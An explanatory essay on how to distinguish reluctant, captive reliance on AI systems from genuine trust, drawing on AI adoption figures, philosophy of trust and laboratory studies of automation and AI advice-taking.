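# Telling reluctant reliance on AI from genuine trust: the behavioural evidence

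## Why usage figures cannot tell trust from captivity

Some people trust an artificial intelligence system and approve of using it. Others use it because their employer requires it, because their competitors use it, or because leaving would be too expensive or disruptive. People in the second group are reluctantly reliant if they also disapprove of their own use. The difference matters to anyone who reads adoption as a sign that a product serves its users.

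OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference. A month later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had announced more than one billion monthly active users for its AI assistant app, Gemini, up from 650 million a year before.

Use of an AI product would rise in the same way if people came to trust it, if employers started to require it, or if students started to fear falling behind classmates who had it. OpenAI gave the first explanation when it announced that it had passed one billion active users. Its blog post, which CTV News quoted, said: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." That may be right, but the usage figures can't confirm it. It is also unclear whether even willing use shows that a system serves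 its users.

### What a user count covers

An active user is, roughly, an account or device that did something at least once in a given period. Further details are often missing. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), the August post that first announced the milestone, has no definition of a monthly user. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had not explained how it measured the figure. Alphabet's October results, according to Rijo, included no numbers for daily use or paying subscribers. OpenAI counts by the week and Google by the month. Anyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion, but we can't tell from the weekly figure how much higher it is.

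Someone who asks one question in a month and ignores the answer adds one to the Gemini total, as does someone who hands over half of her working day. Volume figures help a little with this. Rijo reported that the interfaces through which other companies' software calls Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a minute, more than four times the rate of a year earlier. That figure measures how much the models are used but not why, since a compulsory tool in a call centre and a hobbyist's weekend project both produce tokens.

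The published user total for Google's Gemini app does not separate reluctant users from willing ones. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributed most of the adoption to the installation of the app on Android devices. In September 2026 Google also began removing Google Assistant, Gemini's older and simpler predecessor, from phones. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, looked for the option to switch back on three phones and found it gone from all of them. By October users were complaining on Reddit that Gemini was worse at making calls and setting timers, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*. Those complaints are not a representative sample of a billion users, and the removal cannot explain the milestone, which Google announced in August, before the removal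 began. Still, a phone owner who now resents having to use Gemini to set an alarm every morning presumably counts as an active user, just as an enthusiast does.

### The terms

Use is the broadest term and covers any interaction with a system, including opening it and ignoring the reply. Reliance is narrower, because a person relies on a system only when she acts on its output or leaves a task to it, whatever she thinks of it. Philosophers use the word in much the same way. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes up Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. A supposition is weaker than a belief, so a person can rely on a system she distrusts, just as a commuter can plan her morning around a train she half expects to run late.

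*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is one of the definitions that researchers cite most often. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because someone who already knows what a system will do, or who would lose nothing if it made an error, has no need to trust it.

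Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experimenters measure reliance on AI.

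The accidents and failures that open Lee and See's review do not include a worker who distrusts a system but cannot refuse to use it. In one, pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them. Use matched trust in both cases, but the mill operators were able to refuse.

Endorsed use is use that a person approves of on reflection, knowing the alternatives. Captive use is use that would stop or shrink if an outside constraint went away. Reluctant reliance is captive use that the person does not endorse.

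Captivity, on this definition, concerns what someone would do in a situation that has not arisen, but even a detailed usage log records only what people did under the constraints they had. To find out what they would do without those constraints, a researcher has to lift one, find a place where it differs, put a price on leaving, or at least ask them.

### A pilot, a programmer and a clerk

A pilot whose airline requires her to use the autopilot for most of each flight may trust it and think the rule sensible. She is not free to stop using it, but her use is not captive, because she would switch it on without the rule. If she enjoys flying by hand and would do somewhat more of it without the rule, but still thinks the rule is right for her passengers, then some of her use is captive even though she endorses it. People often approve of constraints on themselves, so captive use is not necessarily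 reluctant.

Another example is a programmer who uses a coding assistant but thinks its output is often wrong, so she reads and tests every line before she keeps it. She could cancel her subscription tomorrow, but she would be sorry to lose the assistant.

The programmer matters more than the other two because an analyst who treats low trust as a sign of reluctance will misclassify her. She says no when asked whether she trusts the assistant's code. She trusts the assistant to produce a draft worth reading, but not a correct one. Lee and See call this functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. She also checks the draft, which removes much of the vulnerability that made trust necessary.

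*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which participants made decisions with AI advice and could weigh the evidence behind it. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Across the whole group, participants who were less inclined to rely on the system used the evidence more, though the effect was small. The experiment shows that distrust can lead people to check AI advice rather than refuse it, but it cannot show whether the doubters were glad to have the advice.

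The last example is a clerk whose employer has ordered him to run every application through a tool that he thinks is unreliable and would rather not use. This is a clear case of reluctant reliance. If his daily quota leaves no time for checking, he will accept the tool's output more often than the programmer accepts output from hers. Anyone who ranked the two by how often they accept output would wrongly conclude that the clerk is the one who trusts his tool.

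The student interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found low trust in AI alongside heavy reliance on it, even though nobody had required the students to use it. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to check things privately, without being judged, "so I use it way more than I probably should". Whether this is captive use depends on whether the embarrassment of asking a teacher counts as an outside constraint. If it does, a kinder teacher would reduce the student's use. It is also unclear whether the student endorses their own use, since they evidently like the tool but have doubts about how much they use it.

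### What keeps people using a system

Captivity has at least six sources.

- Orders, from an employer, a school or a public office. These are the easiest to document, and as the pilot shows, the person under orders may agree with them.
- Workload. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the things that lead people to rely on a system apart from any trust in it. Saving time is not captivity in itself, since the programmer saves time too. It turns into captivity when a manager sets targets on the assumption that everybody uses the tool, so that nobody can finish the day's work without it.
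- Switching costs: what a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to another product. Two years of stored conversations can hold a customer who no longer much likes the service.
- Competition with other users. A freelancer may take up AI only because rivals who have it can quote lower prices. At the extreme lies the collective trap, a product that each person wants while others have it, though many users would prefer that nobody had it.
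- Habit. This one is awkward, because a habit is inside the person and the definition of captive use speaks of outside constraints. It belongs here as far as it works like a switching cost, when breaking the habit takes an effort that the user would be glad to be spared.
- Lack of alternatives, as when Google removed Assistant. The alternative may also survive on paper and be useless, like a telephone line that nobody answers.

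These sources often act together, but each needs a different test. A manager can suspend an order to use AI for a month and see whether people keep using it. That kind of test doesn't work for a collective trap, because a freelancer who gives up AI alone still has to compete with rivals who use it. Her continued use looks voluntary, and she may truthfully report that nobody is making her use it.

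### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers think that talk of trust in AI is confused. Their argument starts with Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from reliance by its dependence on the other party's good will. We merely rely on things like tides and microwave doors. In Baier's account, trusting someone means accepting that they could show us ill will but not expecting them to. Later philosophers disagreed about whether good will was the right condition, and some proposed a moral commitment or a belief about the other person's interests instead. Most still treated trust as what Katherine Hawley summed up as reliance plus some extra factor.

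On this argument, an AI system has no good will and cannot make commitments, so the extra factor is missing and only reliance is left. Ferrario names Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley (both 2020) as recent defenders of this view. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) quote a blunter verdict, that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense".

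Ferrario objects that defining trust as reliance on good will has problems even when applied to human beings, and gives two examples. The first, from Richard Holton, is a confidence trickster who relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. This shows that relying on good will is not sufficient for trust, but the case against trusting machines requires only that good will be necessary. The second example is a stronger objection. In professional life, people often trust a colleague for being competent, with little regard to affection or morals. If that is real trust, good will is not necessary, and a machine's lack of it does not settle whether people can trust it.

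Everett and colleagues, who are mostly psychologists, argue that even if the philosophers are right about what trust requires, people apparently still treat AI systems as things one can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". The philosophers could still be right, since a mistaken way of speaking can feel natural. But the finding is enough for measurement, because people's trust can affect their behaviour whether or not AI systems deserve it.

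Ferrario proposes treating trust as a property of reliance rather than a rival to it. Broadly, the less effort a person puts into monitoring a system on which she appropriately relies, the more she trusts it. This account fits the programmer, who monitors everything and so trusts little. It fits the clerk badly, because he fails to monitor only for lack of time. Ferrario partly answers this by saying that good reliance should also rest on the objective qualities that make a system worth relying on, whereas the clerk's rests on an order. That is a reasonable philosophical answer, but it does not help someone who has only a record of who checked what, because the record does not include the clerk's reasons.

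Studies that measure trust in AI mostly avoid this dispute. They define trust as an attitude or a willingness, in Lee and See's sense or something close to it, and do not require the machine to have motives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) is typical in saying that trust involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Willingness matters here because the clerk is vulnerable to his tool's errors, but nobody asked whether he was willing to be. From here on, "trust" has Lee and See's meaning.

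Researchers usually measure the attitude of trust with questionnaires, but as Everett and colleagues point out, these often mix items about the person's trust with items about how capable the system seems. Many researchers also call the behaviour trust, using "trusting behaviour" and "demonstrated trust" as standard names for following a system's advice or handing it a task. The name does little harm in a laboratory where participants are free to ignore the advice. Applied to the clerk, it is false, and it assumes that reliance shows trust, which is the question at issue. That assumption is particularly hard to justify because reported trust predicts behaviour rather weakly.

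Many researchers now study appropriate reliance instead, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured this objectively and found 22, of which 20 used novices as participants. Appropriate reliance is a better target than trust for anyone who cares about correct decisions, but it does not measure consent. If the clerk's tool is right all day and he follows it all day, he has relied on it appropriately, even if he would get rid of it given the choice.

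## Laboratory studies of operators who use automation they may not trust

Since the early 1990s, psychologists who study pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines have recorded trust and behaviour together. Their experiments show how much people use systems they rate poorly. Experimenters can also vary the pressure on participants and see whether use changes, which is close to an ideal test for captive use. Most of the automation they study, such as autopilots, alarms and screening aids, is simpler than a chatbot.

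### The standard experiment

A participant sits at a simulator and runs several tasks at once, often too many to manage comfortably. An automatic system can take over some of the tasks or recommend what to do. The experimenters program it to be right a fixed share of the time, such as 90 percent. The computer logs what the participant does, and she rates her trust on a questionnaire before, between or after the trials.

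Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, so experimenters have to put something at stake. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field's methods, mentions a simulated pasteurisation plant whose operators could earn performance bonuses and a route planner for convoys that might come under simulated attack.

Laboratory studies have an advantage over adoption figures because the trust rating and the behaviour come from the same person working with the same system. Their main weakness is that participants have usually known the system for only an hour or two, will never use it again, and don't risk losing a job or a customer by switching it off.

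### What researchers log

Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in automation, nine of them behavioural. The table lists seven of the nine, along with eye tracking, which Kohn and colleagues class as physiological. It omits two that matter little here, the joint performance of person and machine and the money a person stakes on the machine in an investment game. The last column is inference, because nobody designed these measures to detect reluctance.

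| Measure | What researchers log | Usual reading | What reluctant reliance might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The person hands over a task she could do herself | Trust | Rare, except in tasks she cannot keep up with |
| Compliance | She follows a recommendation, alarm or prompt | Trust | Frequent when she is busy, with little delegation |
| Reliance (narrow sense) | She leaves the system running and does not override it | Trust, or complacency | Long periods of use, because overriding costs time or breaks a rule |
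| Intervention | She takes back control | Distrust | Frequent if she may intervene, absent if she may not |
| Decision time | How long she takes to accept or reject advice | Quick means trust | Slow if she has time for her doubts, quick if she has a quota |
| Response time | How long she takes to react to an event that the system should handle | Slow means trust, because she was unprepared | Quick, because she was expecting a failure |
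| Verification | She opens the raw data or double-checks the result | Distrust | Frequent, alongside heavy use |
| Eye tracking | How often and how long she looks at the system's display | Frequent looks mean distrust | Many glances at a system that stays on |

The most promising sign of reluctant reliance is heavy use with frequent checking. Operators who trust a system should use it and check it little, and those who distrust it should hardly use it if they are free to refuse, so neither group should show this combination.

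Even so, the combination wrongly identifies the programmer from the earlier examples as reluctant and misses the clerk, who is reluctant but has no time to check.

Research on alarms also uses compliance in an older, narrower sense, to mean responding when an alarm sounds, and uses reliance to mean carrying on when it is silent. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a flight task and a signalling system that was right 60 or 90 percent of the time. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. The false-alarm rate affected only compliance, and the miss rate affected only reliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, so trust can shape what operators do. Below, compliance means accepting a system's prompt or recommendation, and reliance has its broad meaning unless a study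 defines it otherwise.

Delegation is probably better evidence of willingness than compliance is, because it takes initiative. A busy person may accept a prompt simply because it appeared. But a clerk might also start his tool unprompted every morning just because he has a quota to meet.

### Seventeen Army aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory that recorded delegation and compliance separately. The 17 participants were Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, and 16 were men. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator that presents target tracking, resource management, system monitoring and communications tasks at the same time.

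The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the researchers counted doing so as delegation. If performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt appeared on the screen, and switching on the automation in response counted as compliance. Reliance was the total time the automation was on. The automation was about 70 percent accurate in two of the trials and 90 percent in the other two.

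Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on trait trust, their general readiness to trust technology. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist on state trust, their trust in the automation they had just used. They also rated their workload on a sliding scale during the trials.

Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust (p = .047). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no real relationship existed, and researchers conventionally look for a value below .05. Neither kind of trust predicted reliance. The p-values for delegation were .738 for trait trust and .990 for state trust, and those for compliance were .716 and .386. The automation's accuracy also made no detectable difference to its use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have regarded even 70 percent accuracy as good enough.

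Delegation depended heavily on the task. Across the 68 trials, aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Compliance was instead associated with higher workload ratings, which averaged 20.8 where aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 where they did not.

The experiment found no link between trust and use, which is evidence against a very strong link but compatible with a moderate one. A simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) If the correlation in such a sample were exactly zero, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about −0.48 to 0.48. The aviators reported their state trust in each of the four trials, which adds some information about it, but they reported their trait trust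 only once.

The checklist may also have been too general. Aviators used it to rate the automation as a whole, but they decided separately whether to delegate each of four tasks. An aviator might trust the automation to track a target but not to handle a radio call. Lee and See call this functional specificity. A single score per trial cannot explain why she would delegate one task and not the other.

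Delegation was more strongly associated with total automation time than compliance was, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. Ranes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people use automation for longer when they have chosen it themselves. The timing of the prompts could also explain the result. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so an aviator who waited for one had less of the five-minute trial left in which to use automation. The difference between the coefficients is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, their standard errors (0.041 and 0.052) imply a standard error of about 0.066 for the difference of 0.116, which is therefore less than two standard errors from zero.

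Ten percent more automation time was associated with a score about one point higher. More automation was not associated with lower workload ratings, perhaps because the aviators were still watching the automation, as Ranes and colleagues suggest. An aviator who distrusted the system could still have welcomed the extra points. The experiment shows at most that use can vary independently of trust ratings, and provides no evidence that anyone used the automation against their wishes.

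### How closely trust and use go together

A review with a larger sample, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), collected correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence, the review's term for reliance in the broad sense. The average correlation across people was low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more.

An earlier version of the review appears in Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton found 14 articles on trust and dependence and calculated an average correlation of 0.15, though the dissertation's discussion gives 0.13. At 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the differences in use. An experimenter would need roughly 350 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small,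 so the aviators' results are what one would expect if 0.15 is the true figure.

The 25 correlations Patton lists between trust and use, reliance or compliance vary widely around the average, from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. The highest comes from an experiment with six people. One study reported a significant correlation for reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one for compliance, so the true average may be slightly lower.

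The correlation of 0.15 may understate how much trust matters. Questionnaires measure trust imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. The figure also compares different people, so it can miss how each person's use changes with their trust. A cautious operator and another who starts from a much higher point might each use a system less whenever their trust drops, yet their combined data could show almost no correlation.

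Experiments that change the reliability of the automation come closer to testing this. Patton found six such experiments, in which trust and dependence generally rose and fell with reliability. Patton and Wickens later found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. That comparison requires converting a rating scale and a rate of use into common units, so "twice" is probably best treated as approximate. If it is broadly right, an improvement that users notice and appreciate may produce only a small change in usage data.

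In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 online participants who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automatic aid's answer and could then change their own. This method is common in research on advice. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Trust ratings barely changed in either group. The tendency to switch to the aid's answer increased in the first group and decreased in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

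One possible explanation for why people followed the aid more as it improved, without trusting it more, is that an accurate aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong. People who are wrong about a near-even mix of colours may also be less sure of themselves, so they would switch to the aid's answer more often even without noticing that it had improved. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about users who find out when a system has failed them.

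Self-confidence matters outside that experiment too. According to an account that goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments of the early 1990s, operators hand over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves to do it. In an experiment with a simulated warehouse, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Someone who rates her trust in the system at four out of ten and her confidence in herself at three may be happy to hand over the job, even though her low trust rating alone would make her look reluctant.

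Some settings also weaken the link between trust and use. In *Trust in automation* (2015), Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers. They divided trust into a general disposition, a response to the situation and an attitude learned from experience with the system. In Patton's summary of their theory, reliance follows trust less closely when operators have less freedom to decide and when they cannot judge how much the automation is helping. Time limits, the effort of switching the system on and the available alternatives can change reliance without changing trust. Lee and See had earlier argued that trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex to understand fully.

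Trust and use are normally only weakly correlated, even among people who are free to refuse a system. Patton's average correlation of 0.15 comes from laboratory tasks in which participants could generally decline the automation or its advice. Compulsion can also remove the correlation, partly because if a rule makes everybody use a system all day, use no longer varies with trust or anything else. Finding no relationship between trust and use among staff therefore isn't enough to show an employer that they use the system only because they have to.

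### Workload as a cause of reliance

The aviators' compliance with prompts rose with their workload, but Ranes and colleagues did not vary workload independently of other events in the trial. An aviator who was struggling would have reported a high workload and also seen more prompts. A better test would randomly assign people to light or heavy workloads.

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a US Air Force master's thesis, Daly (2002) studied how 40 students and officer cadets used automation. They played weapons directors on a surveillance aircraft, sending their own planes to intercept enemy ones. They could direct each plane by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept the system's recommendations. A menu let them accept all the current recommendations at once. Daly measured use as the share of recommendations they accepted.

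Half the participants had about two and a half times as many resources to manage and faced a correspondingly larger attacking force. Separately, half read a briefing saying that an attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. Daly expected people with a heavy workload to rely on the automation to keep up, even when they had reason to doubt it.

People who trusted the system more accepted more of its recommendations, but this relationship appeared weaker under a heavy load. That fits Daly's expectation, but the relationship could weaken either because doubters accept more recommendations when they are busy or because trusting people accept fewer, perhaps by missing them. Only the first is reliance in spite of distrust. The experiment was also small, with 20 people at each level of load.

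Reviewers often cite a 2004 paper by David Biros and colleagues for the claim that busy people rely on automation because they are short of mental resources. Biros chaired Daly's thesis committee, and the paper probably reports the same experiment as the thesis, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Patton expected that an operator with a very difficult task would "almost be forced to depend on the automation", regardless of trust, but found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence. In one, a heavier load raised both trust and compliance, while reliance in the narrow sense was highest under the light load. In another, load affected neither trust nor reliance. In Patton's own experiments, making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation. In a task about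 detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and the hardest of four levels, and in a further experiment the workload people perceived influenced their use.

Workload may also change trust itself. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust increases with task difficulty. A busy person who accepts a recommendation may really trust the system more at that moment, if only because she has less confidence in herself. That trust may be misplaced. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes people who defer to automation on hard problems although they would do better alone, which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". The same paper points out that hard problems can also make the automation fail more often and more visibly, and visible failures reduce trust.

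Workload probably makes people sometimes use automation they would otherwise decline, but the effect is neither universal nor well measured. The method is more useful than the results so far. An experimenter who sets the load is like a manager who sets a quota, and use that drops when the load drops is captive use. To find out whether it is also reluctant, the experimenter would have to ask participants whether they would rather have worked without the system. Daly's questionnaire covered trust, predictability and dependability, and the aviators rated trust and workload.

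Patton considers the operator who distrusts a system "but must depend on it". The conflict could cause stress and make her monitor the automation more, leaving less attention for her other work. An operator who trusted the same equipment and used it just as much would find the job easier. This is plausible, but Patton offers it as a reason for future research, not as a finding. If it is right, reluctant reliance adds to the operator's stress and harms her other work, and a record of how much she uses the automation would not show either effect.

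### Does more checking mean less trust?

Many researchers treat checking as the best behavioural sign of distrust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, explains that drivers who trust a car that can steer, brake and watch the road will probably leave the automation on and pay less attention to the driving. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, stronger than the link between trust and use, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

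The figure rests on very little data. It averages three correlations, two of them apparently from the same 35 people and the third from a group of six. Patton left out a fourth study, in which 45 participants could open additional information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion. In that study the correlation was positive, at 0.35, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at the information more. Patton excluded it because clicking for information and making sense of it takes more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason, but opening the source behind an AI system's answer is much more like clicking than glancing. Including the fourth study weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

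A positive correlation between checking an aid and trusting it is easy to explain. Someone who checks an aid several times and finds it right has good reason to trust it more. Conscientious people might also be more likely to read the evidence and to give the aid a considered, favourable rating.

How much people check a system's work depends on more than trust. Kohn and colleagues note that checking takes time and effort, and that some experimenters add an explicit delay, such as 30 seconds for each check. People also rely on themselves more when the risk is high. An engineer who expects a system to fail once in a thousand cases may check every case if a failure could kill someone, and skip the checks if a failure would only misplace a comma.

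How often operators check automation can depend on their workload as well as their trust. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that operators with too little to do may check routinely. In one workload study in Patton's review, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust fell. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data would have concluded that their trust was rising.

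Rules also affect how often operators check automation. If an airline requires its pilots to cross-check the autopilot at set points in a flight, a pilot who follows the rule will look at her instruments often, whatever she thinks of the autopilot. If the airline dropped the rule, pilots would suddenly appear more trusting in its monitoring data because they would be checking less often.

Checking is therefore most informative when stakes, workload and rules stay the same and only the system changes. Laboratories can hold those conditions fixed, but none of them is fixed in records of people checking AI answers in real conversations. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-reports of trust. This would reveal the clerk's doubts but would not distinguish him from the programmer, who has doubts too. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask both whether they would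 give the tool up, or offer them the chance to do so.

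## Experiments on how people take advice from AI

A chatbot or a diagnostic program usually recommends an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. To study that decision, experimenters give people questions, show them an AI's answers and record how often participants follow the AI. These experiments measure quite precisely whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. They reveal much less about unwilling use, because participants can nearly always ignore the advice without penalty.

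### One answer or two

In a one-step experiment, a participant sees the question and the AI's advice together and answers once. In a two-step experiment, she answers, sees the advice and then answers again.

If a radiologist in a one-step experiment reports a fracture and the AI does too, she may have spotted it herself or followed the AI, and her answer doesn't show which. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, recorded workers' first answers to avoid this ambiguity. With a control group that works without the AI, a one-step experiment can still show how much the advice changed answers on average, but not whose answers it changed. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps and four used one, so at least two used both.

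Outside the laboratory, people usually ask a chatbot a question without first writing down their own answer.

Answering first may also change how people treat the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared the two designs in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), with 298 participants who imagined working in a university's student support office. Participants predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. An earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues had suggested that people who answer first accept wrong advice less often. In this study, their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step group. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on those particular cases. Still, it would be unwise to treat acceptance rates from the two designs as measuring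 the same thing.

### The measures

Researchers calculate several rates from these experiments. The following definitions are common.

- **Agreement rate** = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all final answers.
- **Switch rate** = switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differ from the AI's.
- **Over-reliance** = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ first answers that differ from a wrong AI answer.
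- **Under-reliance** = failures to switch to a correct AI answer ÷ first answers that differ from a correct AI answer.
- **Weight of advice** = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|.

Researchers use weight of advice for numerical answers. If someone values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, her weight of advice is 0.5, the $50,000 she moved divided by the $100,000 between her first estimate and the AI's. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix. The formula uses distances, so a person who moves away from the advice also gets a positive weight, and researchers have to check the direction separately.

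An example shows the difference between agreement and switching. Asha and Ben each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions in two steps.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that match the AI's | 15 | 8 |
| First answers that differ | 5 | 12 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 1 | 8 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 16 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 67% |

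A one-step experiment would have recorded only the agreement rate, which is the same for Asha and Ben. Asha's own views mostly match the AI's answers already, and she keeps her view in four of the five cases where she disagrees. Ben gives up his view in most cases where he disagrees.

Whether Ben is right to switch depends on whether the advice is correct. Suppose the AI is correct in nine of his 12 disagreements with it and wrong in three. If he switches in seven of the nine and one of the three, he rejects correct advice in two of nine cases, an under-reliance of 22 percent, and accepts wrong advice in one of three, an over-reliance of 33 percent.

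Other researchers would report different numbers for the same behaviour, so an over-reliance figure means little without its denominator. Raees and Papangelis divide by all disagreements, which makes Ben's over-reliance one in 12, or 8 percent. Spillner and colleagues count every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases where the participant had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

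Raees and Papangelis trace some of this confusion to competing ideas of appropriate reliance. Ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view and compare only the final answer with the advice. Another ten follow a 2023 proposal by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which considers only cases where the advice could have corrected or misled someone. Schemmer's relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after good advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that a person keeps after bad advice. Ben scores 78 percent on the first measure and 67 percent on the second. The remaining two studies assess whether the AI's influence leaves people's decisions better or worse.

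Schemmer's approach seems better for judging whether someone can tell good advice from bad, since it doesn't count happening to agree with the AI as good judgment. But it requires a known correct answer and a record of the person's answer before they saw the advice, and everyday chatbot use often provides neither.

### Does trust predict who takes the advice?

Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment filled in a trust questionnaire after the last student. They had agreed with the AI in 73.3 percent of cases. Those who answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice switched to its answer in 34.7 percent of the cases where they had first disagreed. If this group's final agreement rate was close to the overall one, roughly 60 percent of its first answers already matched the AI's, so most of the agreement did not depend on the advice.

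Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in each. The correlation is a little stronger than Patton's average of 0.15 for older kinds of automation. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a very similar result from an online experiment with dermatologists, in which trust explained 5.8 percent of the variation in reliance.

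Some participants relied on AI more than their trust would suggest. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others did but followed it about as often. Low self-confidence may explain this, as it can with older automation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a fictional city's flood budget after reading expert advice, and then again after chatting with an AI that argued against the experts. Participants who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the AI, but did not trust it more. Nobody in either experiment had to follow the AI.

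*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) appears to contradict these weak correlations. The study examined whether trust predicts a person's next decision. Sixty laypeople answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems in two steps with a simulated AI. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Correlations between that rating and the switch rate on the next problem ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

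These correlations are high largely because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from averages. They pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust, then correlated the levels with their switch rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If the switch rate rose steadily from 20 percent at a trust rating of 0 to 60 percent at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at every level, the correlation across the 11 averages would be 1, but across individual decisions it would be only about 0.26. Trust can therefore have a clear effect on average and still be a poor predictor of what one person will do next.

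Pooling also makes two explanations hard to tell apart. Switching may be rarer at low trust because people switch less after losing trust, or because the low ratings come mostly from a few sceptics who seldom switch anyway.

The doctors' results show how much trust can affect whether they accept an AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when their trust was higher. These figures come from only 20 doctors.

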